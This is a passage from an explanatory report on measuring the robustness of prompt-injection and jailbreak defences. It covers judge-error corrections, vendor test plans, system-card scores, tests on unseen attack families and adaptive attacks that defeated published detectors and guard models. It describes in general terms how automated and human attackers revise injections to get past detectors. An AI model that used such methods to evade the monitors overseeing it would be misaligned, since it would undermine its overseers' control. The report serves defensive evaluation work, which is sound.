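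Many of the requests in that study were also harmless, so their high success rates may not mean that the models were very unsafe. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories of prohibited use. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the providers' policies would forbid. Depending on the model, between 31 and 52 percent of the plain requests succeeded at the first attempt, and in some categories 80 to 94 percent did.

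Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in this category against OpenAI's policy. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several asked whether the model could do something prohibited without asking it to do so. The high success rates are therefore poor evidence of a weakness. Comparing categories is risky even when all the requests are harmful, because nobody has checked that requests in different categories are equally difficult.

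### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A log can show whether a detector raised an alarm, but a test of the whole system often needs a judge. Let a be the true attack success rate, c the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises and w the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues show that for single attempts, the expected result is

observed rate = c·a + w·(1 − a).

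Rearranging this gives

a = (observed rate − w) / (c − w).

Suppose the observed rate is 6 percent, and the judge recognises 90 percent of successes but also counts 4 percent of failures as successes. The corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 2.3 percent. Well over half of the apparent successes were the judge's mistakes. This is the base-rate problem again, since most outputs are failures and even a small error rate on them produces many false successes.

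The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of w. If the 4 percent comes from 100 failed attacks checked by people, its interval runs from about 1.6 to 9.8 percent, and the true attack success rate could be from zero to 5 percent. With 1,000 checked failures, the range for the success rate narrows to between 0.7 and 3.5 percent. Both success-rate ranges leave out the sampling error in the 6 percent and in the judge's recognition of successes. A company with a strict target should therefore spend much of its checking budget on attacks that failed.

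A judge can also make different mistakes on different systems. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attackers achieve half their goals against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. But it tends to miss successes against one and count failures as successes against the other, so the reported rates are 46 and 60 percent. A study by Andriushchenko and colleagues shows a similar problem in practice. A judge based on fixed rules gave a jailbreak a success rate of 24 percent against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64 and 36 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

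The email company can avoid part of this problem by planting a dummy secret and searching outgoing messages for it. An exact match is hard to dispute, but the search would miss a secret that the assistant had translated or paraphrased. It also would not detect a misstated payment, so some outcomes would still need a judge.

### A test plan for commercial products

Independent tests of commercial defences have started to appear. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) is a plan for testing products that inspect the inputs and outputs of language models. SecureIQLab wrote it to comply with the standard of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body that sets rules for fair and open testing of security products. The laboratory considered 18 products for inclusion and scheduled the results for 20 July 2026.

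SecureIQLab made several good choices in designing the test. It uses each vendor's recommended default settings and allows no special tuning, which stops vendors from choosing a threshold to suit the test. It also isolates the vendors' test environments, discloses any departure from the defaults and applies scoring adjustments equally to all vendors. The company says it funds the test itself, although vendors can pay to use the results in marketing.

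SecureIQLab's sample consists of 32 scenarios, eight of which are harmless. The other 24 include direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of personal data and poisoned documents. They also include floods of requests and invented citations, which are not attacks on the model in the usual sense. Automated scripts and human testers carry out the attacks, and SecureIQLab wants the testers to be creative and evasive. It will run each test case for "multiple iterations", but it does not specify the number of iterations, how many different attacks each scenario contains or whether it will report uncertainty intervals. It invites readers to contact it for details of the scenarios.

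The precision of the results depends on these numbers. If each scenario contained one attack and the 24 were a random sample, a product that stopped them all could still have a true miss rate of 12 percent. Repeating the same attacks would add little. With ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.8 between runs, the 240 results would give about as much information as 29 independent attacks. If the scenarios contain hundreds of distinct attacks, the results could be far more precise, and SecureIQLab could make that clear by publishing the counts.

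The eight harmless scenarios are well chosen, as they include security training material, quoted attacks and invoice numbers that look like passwords. Because they all resemble attacks in some way, the results will measure how products handle difficult harmless inputs, not how many false alarms they raise in ordinary use. SecureIQLab says it aims to measure precision, but precision also depends on how common attacks are, which cannot be determined from a set of scenarios.

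The laboratory's scores will combine blocking and logging, so they will not be detection rates. For each attack, a product gets 100 percent for blocking and logging it, 75 percent for blocking it without a useful log, 25 percent for logging it without blocking it, and zero for doing neither. An average of 75 percent could belong to a product that blocked every attack but kept no useful logs, or to one that blocked and logged three quarters of the attacks and missed the rest. The laboratory also weights results by risk. To check a product against a 95 percent detection target, a buyer would need the number of attacks with each of the four outcomes.

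### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol

AI developers report robustness in system cards, documents that describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) appeared on 7 October 2026 and has a section on prompt injection. According to a Chinese press report of the card, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, the two models scored as follows:

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
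| Instruction hierarchy | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 97.13% | 95.80% |

The instruction-hierarchy test measures whether the model follows its owner's instructions when other text contradicts them. Both scores are closer to one minus an attack success rate than to a detection rate.

The press report identifies GPT-Red as the source of the attacks but gives neither the number of attacks nor the number of attempts per goal. If the scores are simple shares, 99.99 percent requires at least 6,667 results, because one failure in a smaller test would round to 99.98 percent or less. But 97.13 percent could come from as few as 174 results with five failures, which would have an interval of 93.5 to 98.8 percent. With 10,000 results, the interval would be about 96.8 to 97.4 percent. Only the larger test would support a claim that the model resists more than 95 percent of these attacks.

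The number of attempts makes an even bigger difference. If GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 percent of single attempts, an attacker with 24 independent tries would have about an even chance of success. If GPT-Red instead failed at 97.13 percent of its goals after 24 tries at each, the model would be far more robust. For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI tested several attack budgets, and both GPT-6 models reportedly did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every one. Results at several budgets are much more useful than a single score because customers can look up the budget that matches their threat model.

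The source of the attacks also affects how well the scores generalize. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming model trained through self-play, which OpenAI uses both to find weaknesses and to make its models more robust. A model trained against GPT-Red may resist its attacks better than attacks from other sources, much as a detector does better on the collection its developers used. Testing with attacks from a separate source would show how large this effect is.

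*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) treats the difference between 99.99 and 97.13 percent as a gap between the model's direct and indirect defences. Indirect injection may well be harder to resist, but the two scores come from different tests, and harder attacks in the indirect test could produce the same difference.

Comparing models from different months is also risky. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94 percent against GPT-5.6 Luna. Subtracting the October scores from 100 gives 2.87 percent for GPT-6 Sol and 4.20 percent for GPT-6 Luna. We can safely conclude that Sol became about a quarter less vulnerable and Luna over 40 percent more so only if OpenAI used the same attacks, attempts and judge both times.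 In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that its scores for disallowed content are generally not comparable with scores published elsewhere, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

That earlier card also shows that a score with three decimals can be based on few examples. On extremist content, recent models scored 0.925, 0.962 and 0.981. The smallest test that could produce all three scores has 53 conversations. If the test was that size, GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.962 means 51 out of 53, with an interval of about 87 to 99 percent. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for this test and ran the model without its usual system-level safeguards, so the score does not estimate the failure rate for ChatGPT users.

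OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, less than six weeks after the October card. An email company that moved its assistant to the new model would have to run its own tests again. This is a good reason to automate the tests and to keep a supply of attacks that nobody has used yet.

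## Testing on kinds of attack the detector has never seen

A static test measures the average detection rate over a list of known attacks. It cannot sample techniques that attackers have yet to invent. Adding more known attacks narrows the confidence interval, but the estimate still applies only to known attacks.

How much this matters depends on how common new techniques are. Let s be the share of future attacks that use a new technique, K the detection rate on known kinds of attack and U the detection rate on new ones. Then

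overall detection rate = (1 − s)·K + s·U.

Suppose 90 percent of attacks on the email assistant are of known kinds and the detector flags 99 percent of those. If it misses every attack of a new kind, the overall detection rate is 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1 percent. The company cannot guarantee a higher rate from its results on known attacks alone. To reach 95 percent overall, the detector has to flag (0.95 − 0.891)/0.1, or 59 percent, of the attacks of new kinds.

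| Share of attacks that are new | Guaranteed overall rate | Detection of new attacks needed for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.0% | None |
| 5% | 94.1% | 19% |
| 10% | 89.1% | 59% |
| 20% | 79.2% | 79% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 91% |

With 10 percent new attacks, even perfect detection of the known kinds would lower the required U only from 59 to 50 percent. Testing on more known attacks also helps little. If the detector flags 297 of 300 known attacks, the interval for K is 97.1 to 99.7 percent, and the overall rate could be from 87.4 to 99.7 percent, depending on U. With 30,000 known attacks and the same detection rate, the overall rate could still be from 89.0 to 99.2 percent.

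The share of new attacks, s, may also rise after the company installs a good detector, because attackers whose usual techniques keep failing have a reason to look for others.

Since testers cannot measure U directly, they measure detection of attacks that are new to the detector, though not to the world.

### Leaving out a whole attack family

The easiest way to test a detector on an unseen kind of attack is to treat a known attack family as if it were new. The tester removes every example of that family from the training data, trains the detector and sets its threshold without them, and then tests the detector on the removed examples. Repeating this for each family gives a list of detection rates, and the lowest rate deserves as much attention as the average.

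Testing on an attack family omitted from training assumes that future attacks will differ from current ones about as much as current families differ from one another. The test is too easy if the families are defined too narrowly, because attacks similar to the omitted ones stay in the training data. The developers may also have designed the detector with the omitted family in mind, and removing examples from the training data does not undo that.

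Lee and colleagues tested whether their Mahalanobis detector, tuned on a simple one-step attack, could detect three more complex attacks. They used two networks and three image datasets, which gives 18 comparisons with the same detector tuned on the attack it faced. In 14 of them, AUROC fell by less than two percentage points or rose slightly. But for one network that reads house numbers, AUROC on the DeepFool attack fell from 95.7 to 72.2 percent. The average loss over all 18 comparisons was 3.1 points, so anyone who saw just the average would miss this drop.

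An older detector in the same experiments, which combined the rarity of a picture's features with the classifier's uncertainty, did far worse. In one case its AUROC fell from 96.8 to 3.1 percent. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the detector nearly always rated an attacked picture as more normal than an ordinary one. This may be because the simple attack leaves the classifier unsure, while a many-step attack can make it unusually confident.

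All four attacks in these experiments use the classifier's gradients to choose small changes to pixels. The mild losses therefore show how well the detector detects related attacks, but not how well it would detect an attack that uses stickers on a road sign.

Results for prompt injection vary at least as much. The text patterns in Munirathinam's tool detected 85.2, 64.0 and 55.2 percent of attacks in his three outside collections. The rates differed largely because the collections contained different mixes of blatant and subtle injections. His detector of sudden changes in writing style had a perfect score on injections he had generated himself, but it detected none of the 30 injections in a set of 50 new business documents.

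Guard models can be just as uneven. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five types of injection on an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with and without Meta's guard model PromptGuard. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 25 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the type. With the guard, the success rate fell to almost zero for three types but was still 20 percent for the fourth and 31 percent for the fifth. The fifth type had succeeded 42 percent of the time without the guard, so the guard stopped only about a quarter of those attacks. The average success rate with the guard was 10 percent, but that figure depends on the mix of attacks, and an owner whose attackers preferred the fifth type would face a much higher rate. PromptGuard's developers may have trained it on some of these types and not others, so the test does not cleanly separate known from unknown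 attacks.

### Training on the past and testing on later attacks

In a time-ordered test, the tester trains the detector on attacks from before a certain date and tests it on later ones. The later attacks include the changes real attackers made, in the proportions the tester observed. Using the result to predict future performance means assuming that attackers will change about as much in the coming months as they did during the test period.

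Much of the evidence comes from malware, because researchers have large dated collections of files. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, tested two published detectors of Android malware on about 130,000 apps from 2014 to 2016, 10 percent of them malicious. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision and the detection rate D:

F1 = 2 · precision · D / (precision + D).

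When they shuffled apps from all three years together before splitting them into training and test sets, the detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores were 0.58 and 0.32. Shuffling raised the scores because malware comes in families, so the training set contained later relatives of the malware in the test set. A detector in use could not have learned from those relatives because they did not exist yet.

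The harmless examples also need to come from the same period as the malicious ones. When Pendlebury and colleagues took harmless and malicious apps from different periods, the scores rose to 0.77 and 0.65, even though the malware in the test was still newer than the malware in training. With mismatched dates, a detector can do well by telling old apps from new ones, for example by the programming interfaces they use. Similarly, if a company tests its email detector on this year's injections and on harmless mail from five years ago, the detector could score well by telling old mail from new.

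F1 can also hide the problem if the test contains too much malware. With 90 percent malware in both the training and test sets, the two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 in the correct time order, about the same as the 0.95 a program would score by flagging every app.

Retraining on recent attacks may not be enough. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, reports that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

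A test on very recent attacks can also mislead because it includes only attacks that somebody has already recognised, and the hardest ones to detect may take months to appear in the data. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped at 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. A company that tests its detector on last month's known injections will likewise probably overestimate its detection rate, and should repeat the test once investigators have had time to find more of that month's injections.

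Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *EMBER2024* by checking files again later. They collected 3.2 million files submitted between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. They trained a detector on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. It detected 94.48 percent of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With 303,000 malicious files in the test, the sampling error is less than a tenth of a percentage point if the files are independent.

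That figure is precise but gives almost no information about new families. Joyce and colleagues identified 75 families that had at least ten files in the test and none in training, but these accounted for only 2,709 malicious files, or 0.9 percent. The detector could have missed all of these files and lost less than one percentage point overall. The real share of files from new families was probably somewhat higher, because many files had no family name and the count excluded families with fewer than ten files.

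Joyce and colleagues also assembled a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had flagged at first. At least five unrelated products flagged each of them in a scan 30 or more days later. To compare the detector's performance on these groups, Joyce and colleagues used the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, where 1 is perfect:

| Malicious files in the test | Share of the test that was malicious | Area under the precision curve |
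|---|---|---|
| All from the last 12 weeks | 50% | 0.997 |
| New families only | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 2.0% | 0.572 |

Some of the drop from the first row comes from the smaller share of malware, because precision falls when attacks are rarer. But the detector scored much better on the new families, which were even rarer than the challenge files, so the challenge files must have been harder to detect. AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence, fell from 0.997 on the full test to 0.954 on the challenge set. This means the chance that the detector rates a random harmless file as more suspicious than a random malicious one rose about 15-fold, from 0.3 to 4.6 percent.

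A new family name therefore doesn't always mean a technique that is hard to detect. The challenge set is closer to what an owner fears, but Joyce and colleagues chose its files because they had got past about 70 products. The result is a useful warning about difficult malware but would be too pessimistic as a forecast for malware in general.

### Attacks invented for the test

Testers can also invent attacks and keep them out of the training data. This method assumes that the invented attacks differ from known ones in much the same way as real attackers' new attacks will.

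The best-known example, ImageNet-UA, tests image classifiers instead of detectors, so its results are accuracy under attack. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) took classifiers trained to resist a common attack, which changes every pixel by a tiny amount, and tested them on six less common ones. These included artificial fog and snow that an algorithm adjusts to cause as many mistakes as possible. Each score compares a classifier's accuracy with that of one trained on the attack being tested, which would score about 100. When the researchers doubled the size of the pixel changes in training, the score on the common attack rose from 82.6 to 89.1, but the average score on the six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.2 to 37.5.

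A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), uses eight unforeseen attacks, among them distortions that resemble wood grain and a kaleidoscope. These are some of the results, as the percentage of pictures classified correctly:

| Classifier | Unaltered pictures | Tiny pixel changes | Average of eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
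| ResNet-50, trained against tiny pixel changes | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |

Training against pixel changes did help ResNet-50 with the unforeseen attacks, but much less than with the attack it had trained on. Its accuracy ranged from 23.9 percent under the wood-grain attack to 0.7 percent under the kaleidoscope. ConvNeXt, a newer and larger classifier with no such training, failed completely against pixel changes but did almost twice as well on the unforeseen attacks. A buyer who compared the two by the usual test alone would have chosen the one that was less accurate on unaltered pictures and under six of the eight unforeseen attacks. (The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the two classifiers also differ in size and design.)

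Once a set of invented attacks is published, developers can train on it. Kang and colleagues advise against this because the score would no longer measure performance on unforeseen attacks. The email company could ask people who have not worked on the detector to invent some injections. The company would test the detector on them once, then move them to its list of known attacks and use new ones for the next test.

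### Estimating how often a new technique will appear

None of these tests estimates s, the share of attacks that will use a new technique. For a single source of attacks, there is a simple method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a source has produced N attacks, and n₁ of them use a technique that appears only once, then

chance that the next attack uses a new technique ≈ n₁ / N.

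Suppose a red team produces 400 successful attacks against the email assistant, and 20 of them each use a technique that no other attack in the collection uses. The estimate is 20/400, so about 5 percent of the team's next successful attacks should use a new technique.

We can see why this works by comparing each of the 400 attacks with the other 399. Exactly 20 use a technique that none of the others use, so 5 percent of the attacks would have looked new if they had arrived last. If the attacks came in no particular order, the 401st should look new about as often.

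The estimate has sampling error. If another ten techniques appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 2 to 8 percent. Suppose the company's real attackers behaved like the red team and the detector flagged 99 percent of attacks of known kinds. If 5 percent of attacks used new techniques, the detector would need to flag 19 percent of those to reach 95 percent overall. At 8 percent, it would need to flag about half.

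Copies can make the estimate too low. If the red team adds a reworded version of each of its 400 attacks, every technique will appear at least twice, and the estimate will fall to zero even though the team has discovered nothing new. Broad categories have a similar effect. If analysts sort all attacks into five groups, each group will probably contain many attacks and none will look new. The company should therefore remove copies and settle on a definition of a technique before it starts counting.

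A bigger limitation is that the 5 percent applies only to this red team, with its skills, tools and habits. If the team works only in English and an attacker writes in Korean, or hides instructions in images, most of that attacker's techniques could be new to the company. An attacker who has read the team's report could avoid everything in it, and then every attack would be new. The estimate is most useful for deciding whether to keep the same team. If almost none of its recent attacks are new, the company will probably learn more from hiring a different one.

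### Counting techniques instead of attacks

Developers also use red-team attacks to retrain their models. He and colleagues tested whether a large collection of these attacks prepares a model for unknown ones, using two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each tool is a language model that learns by trial and error to write injections that work. The researchers ran both on 560 practice tasks against an agent based on Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and collected 4,282.

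They then retrained the agent on each collection and attacked each version in three ways that neither collection had included. The agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked on 47.5 percent of the test tasks by the attack that worked best against it, compared with 27.5 percent for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that this is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of only 40. The intervals, about 33 to 63 percent and 16 to 43 percent, overlap. He and colleagues also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the original Qwen3-4B agent. The percentages therefore describe a difficult test and are not estimates for ordinary tasks.

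He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second way of retraining, in which the agent imitates correct behaviour instead of learning from rewards. They also built a third attack tool, PIPETTE-Red, which gets an extra reward for successful attacks that use new techniques. The table gives the number of hijacked tasks out of 40:

| Agent and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
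|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was larger than RL-Hammer's for both models but gave a worse result in three of the four rows. In two of those, the difference was only one or two tasks, so the evidence that its attacks make worse training data is weak. The advantage of PIPETTE-Red is more consistent. Its collections were the largest of all, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B, so there is nothing wrong with a large collection as such. (The low numbers for imitation are partly misleading, because it made the agents less useful. After imitation training on PISmith's attacks, the Llama agent completed 16 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 40 percent.)

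He and colleagues propose that the older tools find a trick that works and keep rewording it. Both tools have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy this mechanism by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection diverted the agent, and condensed the descriptions into a short list of techniques. Another language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from a separate collection. If a tool kept discovering useful techniques, this rating should have kept rising. For RL-Hammer it levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and for PISmith it stopped rising early in training. PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60. It gets there by adding this term to the tool's reward:

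success × (1 − rating of how well known techniques explain the attack),

where success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. Rewording an old trick earns almost nothing extra, and neither does a new trick that fails.

These results support counting techniques, but they do not prove that variety alone made the difference, because the tools also differed in how they sampled attacks and how many they collected. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgement.

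The same change of unit can alter a detector's score. Suppose 300 of the email company's 400 test attacks use one technique, which the detector flags 99 percent of the time. The other 100 are split equally among ten techniques, which it flags 70 percent of the time. The detector flags 367 of the 400 attacks, or about 92 percent, but its average over the 11 techniques is 73 percent. The average also depends on how finely the company divides techniques, and it is still not an estimate of U, but it stops one popular technique from dominating the result. A list of the 11 separate rates would show the developers which techniques to work on first.

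## Testing against an attacker who adapts to the detector

A real attacker can see what happens to one message and adapt the next, whereas a static test uses a fixed list. The result against such an attacker depends on the detector, what the attacker knows and how many attempts they can make, so the test should produce a curve instead of a single rate.

### From one rate to a curve

Suppose testers give an attacker a set of goals and record, for each goal i, the attempt Tᵢ on which the attacker first succeeds (infinite if they never do). The attack success rate at a budget of b attempts is

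S(b) = share of goals with Tᵢ ≤ b,

and the system resists the remaining 1 − S(b). One long search per goal is enough to draw the whole curve, because S(10) and S(100) come from the same log. The early part may flatter the defence a little, since an attacker who had only ten attempts would probably spend them differently. Each level of knowledge has its own curve. A static test gives roughly one point on the lowest of them, a single attempt by somebody who knows nothing about the detector.

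In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model tested was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. With Gemini 4 Argon also acting as the attacker, the model resisted 87 percent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66 percent at the largest budget. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure, so *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker for prompt injection, reports attack success as a function of the budget.

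A static test can even rank systems in the wrong order. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks each. The attacker started each search with a fixed injection and could revise it, with a limit of 64 attempts in total. The table shows results for four of the agents. The last column, calculated from the first with the formula for repeated attempts, gives an upper bound on the expected success of resending the original injection 64 times.

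| Agent | Original injection succeeds | Success within 64 adapted attempts | Ceiling for 64 plain repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |

Sonnet 5 looks four times as vulnerable as GPT-5.5 when tested with the original injections, but it is less than half as vulnerable once the attacker adapts. Luck and repeated attempts cannot explain the rise in successful attacks on GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5, so the attacker must have gained a great deal from revising the text. They could explain the rise for Sonnet 5, and only a control run that repeats the original injections unchanged would show whether they do.

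The curve also depends on the attacker's goal. Attackers got Sonnet 5 to give a false or manipulated answer on 41 percent of the tasks where that was the goal, and to change something in an application on 8 percent of the other tasks. For the email assistant, the first goal roughly corresponds to misstating a payment in a summary and the second to sending a file.

### What went wrong with the image defences

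Researchers learned most of this from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers at three levels of attacker knowledge. At the lowest level, the attacker did not know there was a detector. At the next, the attacker knew its design and trained a copy to practise on. At the highest, the attacker also had the detector's parameters.

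Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the developers had. They defeated all ten when they had full knowledge. Five detectors made the classifier no more robust, three made it slightly more robust, and two helped only on simple pictures.

Grosse and colleagues built one of these detectors by retraining the classifier with an extra label for adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, it flagged 98.5 percent of attacks that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then searched for pictures that the retrained classifier would give a chosen wrong label instead of the extra one. They succeeded every time, which reduced the detection rate to zero, and the average change to the picture had to grow by only 10 percent.

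The developers' main mistake was to test against weak attacks that ignored the detector. Several also relied on handwritten digits, which turned out to be unusually easy to defend. On small colour photographs, this kind of detector reached 70 percent detection only with a false-alarm rate of 40 percent. Carlini and Wagner also warn that the obvious way of combining the attacker's two aims, fooling the classifier and avoiding the alarm, often made a detector look much stronger than it was, so a failed attack may only mean that the tester should have tried a better one.

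Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined one form of this mistake in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). A defence can make the classifier's gradients useless to an attacker, for example by rounding pixel values or adding randomness, without reducing the number of images that fool the classifier. An attack that follows the gradients then fails, and the defence appears to work. Seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, depended on this effect. Athalye and colleagues overcame six of them completely and one partly by estimating the missing gradients.

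By 2020 most developers knew that they should test adaptively, and many tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences from the field's main conferences and still got past all of them. The developers had tested with incomplete attacks. They had reused a standard attack with small adjustments, or had targeted one part of the defence and ignored another. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no ready-made attack could replace working out how a given defence might fail.

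The defences in these studies were not a random sample. The researchers chose prominent ones and were unusually good at breaking them, and Carlini worked on all three studies. The complete or partial failure of 30 of 32 defences therefore doesn't mean that a new one has a 6 percent chance of surviving. But it is strong evidence that developers' own evaluations are unreliable, because nearly all the defences that failed had passed them.

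### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) repeated the exercise on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three add or optimise instructions in the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate detector, and two (DataSentinel and MELON) run a check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know.

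All their attacks repeat the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the promising candidates and revising them. They ran the cycle in four ways:

- A gradient attack used the model's internal calculations. It was the least reliable, and Nasr and colleagues used it on only one defence.
- In a reinforcement-learning attack, a language model wrote the attacks and was itself retrained on the scores. Each goal got 32 sessions of five attempts per round of training.
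- In a search attack, a language model proposed variations on earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per goal.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. Against two defences that add instructions to the prompt, the success rate rose from as little as 1 percent with fixed attacks to over 95 percent with adaptive ones. The rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2 to 96 percent; in the email contest, attacks written for other systems had succeeded against it 32 percent of the time. Adaptive attacks achieved every goal against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence.

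Against MELON, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded on 76 percent of goals when it had no information about the defence. Adding information about how MELON worked was enough to raise that to 95 percent.

Nasr and colleagues tested the four detectors on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email and chat while reading text that may contain injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, they got these results:

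| Detector | Fixed template succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

For each detector, the median number of queries in successful searches gives the attack success rate at a second, smaller budget. Half of the successful searches against PIGuard took 46 queries or fewer, so its attack success rate was about 36 percent at 46 queries and 71 percent at 800. PIGuard did best of the four, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep its advantage if tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate. The 71 percent figure comes from only 80 cases, so it has an interval of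 about 61 to 80 percent.

The results for GPT-5 Mini show more clearly why static tests are not enough. The fixed template never succeeded against it, with or without any of these detectors, while the search succeeded on between 49 and 81 percent of goals. A company that tested only with the fixed template would have had no reason to prefer one arrangement to another and might have thought them all perfect.

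People did even better than the automated search. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attacked, the search succeeded on 69 percent, while at least one person succeeded on every one. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination and the search ran once. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, and the search beat the other two. The gap between a skilled person and the search was therefore small in 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since.

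The success rate per submission was much lower. Against MELON it ranged from 0.0 to 2.4 percent, depending on the model, although competitors eventually beat every challenge. These rates also can't be used to judge a defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24 percent of submissions succeeded when PromptGuard was present and 9 percent when it was absent, presumably because different people put different amounts of effort into the two challenges.

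Nasr and colleagues warn against using even their main results to compare defences. They followed each defence's original benchmark where they could, and chose the attack they thought most likely to break it. This is a sensible way to test whether a defence can fail, but the difference between an attack success rate of 96 percent against one defence and 71 percent against another may be due to different tasks or a poorer choice of attack.

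### Web agents and jailbreak detectors in 2026

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with pop-ups that look like ordinary notices but have a button leading to a malicious download or page. An attack counts as a success only if the agent completes the harmful action before any alarm. With at most ten rounds of revision, the attack succeeded about 92 percent of the time, averaged over 10 defences for agents that work from screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive the page's code.

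Adaptation explains less of that 92 percent than the title suggests. The unrevised pages already averaged about 78 and 81 percent, because most of the defences hardly reacted to pop-ups without openly malicious text. Adaptation mattered for the few defences that had worked. SnapGuard, which analyses screenshots, held the unrevised pages to 16 percent on one type of agent and 24 percent on the other, but these rates rose to 81 and 78 percent after revision.

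Retraining WARD, a small guard model, on the attack pages cut the attacks' success rate from about 90 percent to zero when the pages stayed the same. But the retrained model also flagged 39 percent of harmless pop-ups on one type of agent and 77 percent on the other, compared with 1 percent before. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The test on unchanged pages also does not show how well the model would work against an attacker who revised them again.

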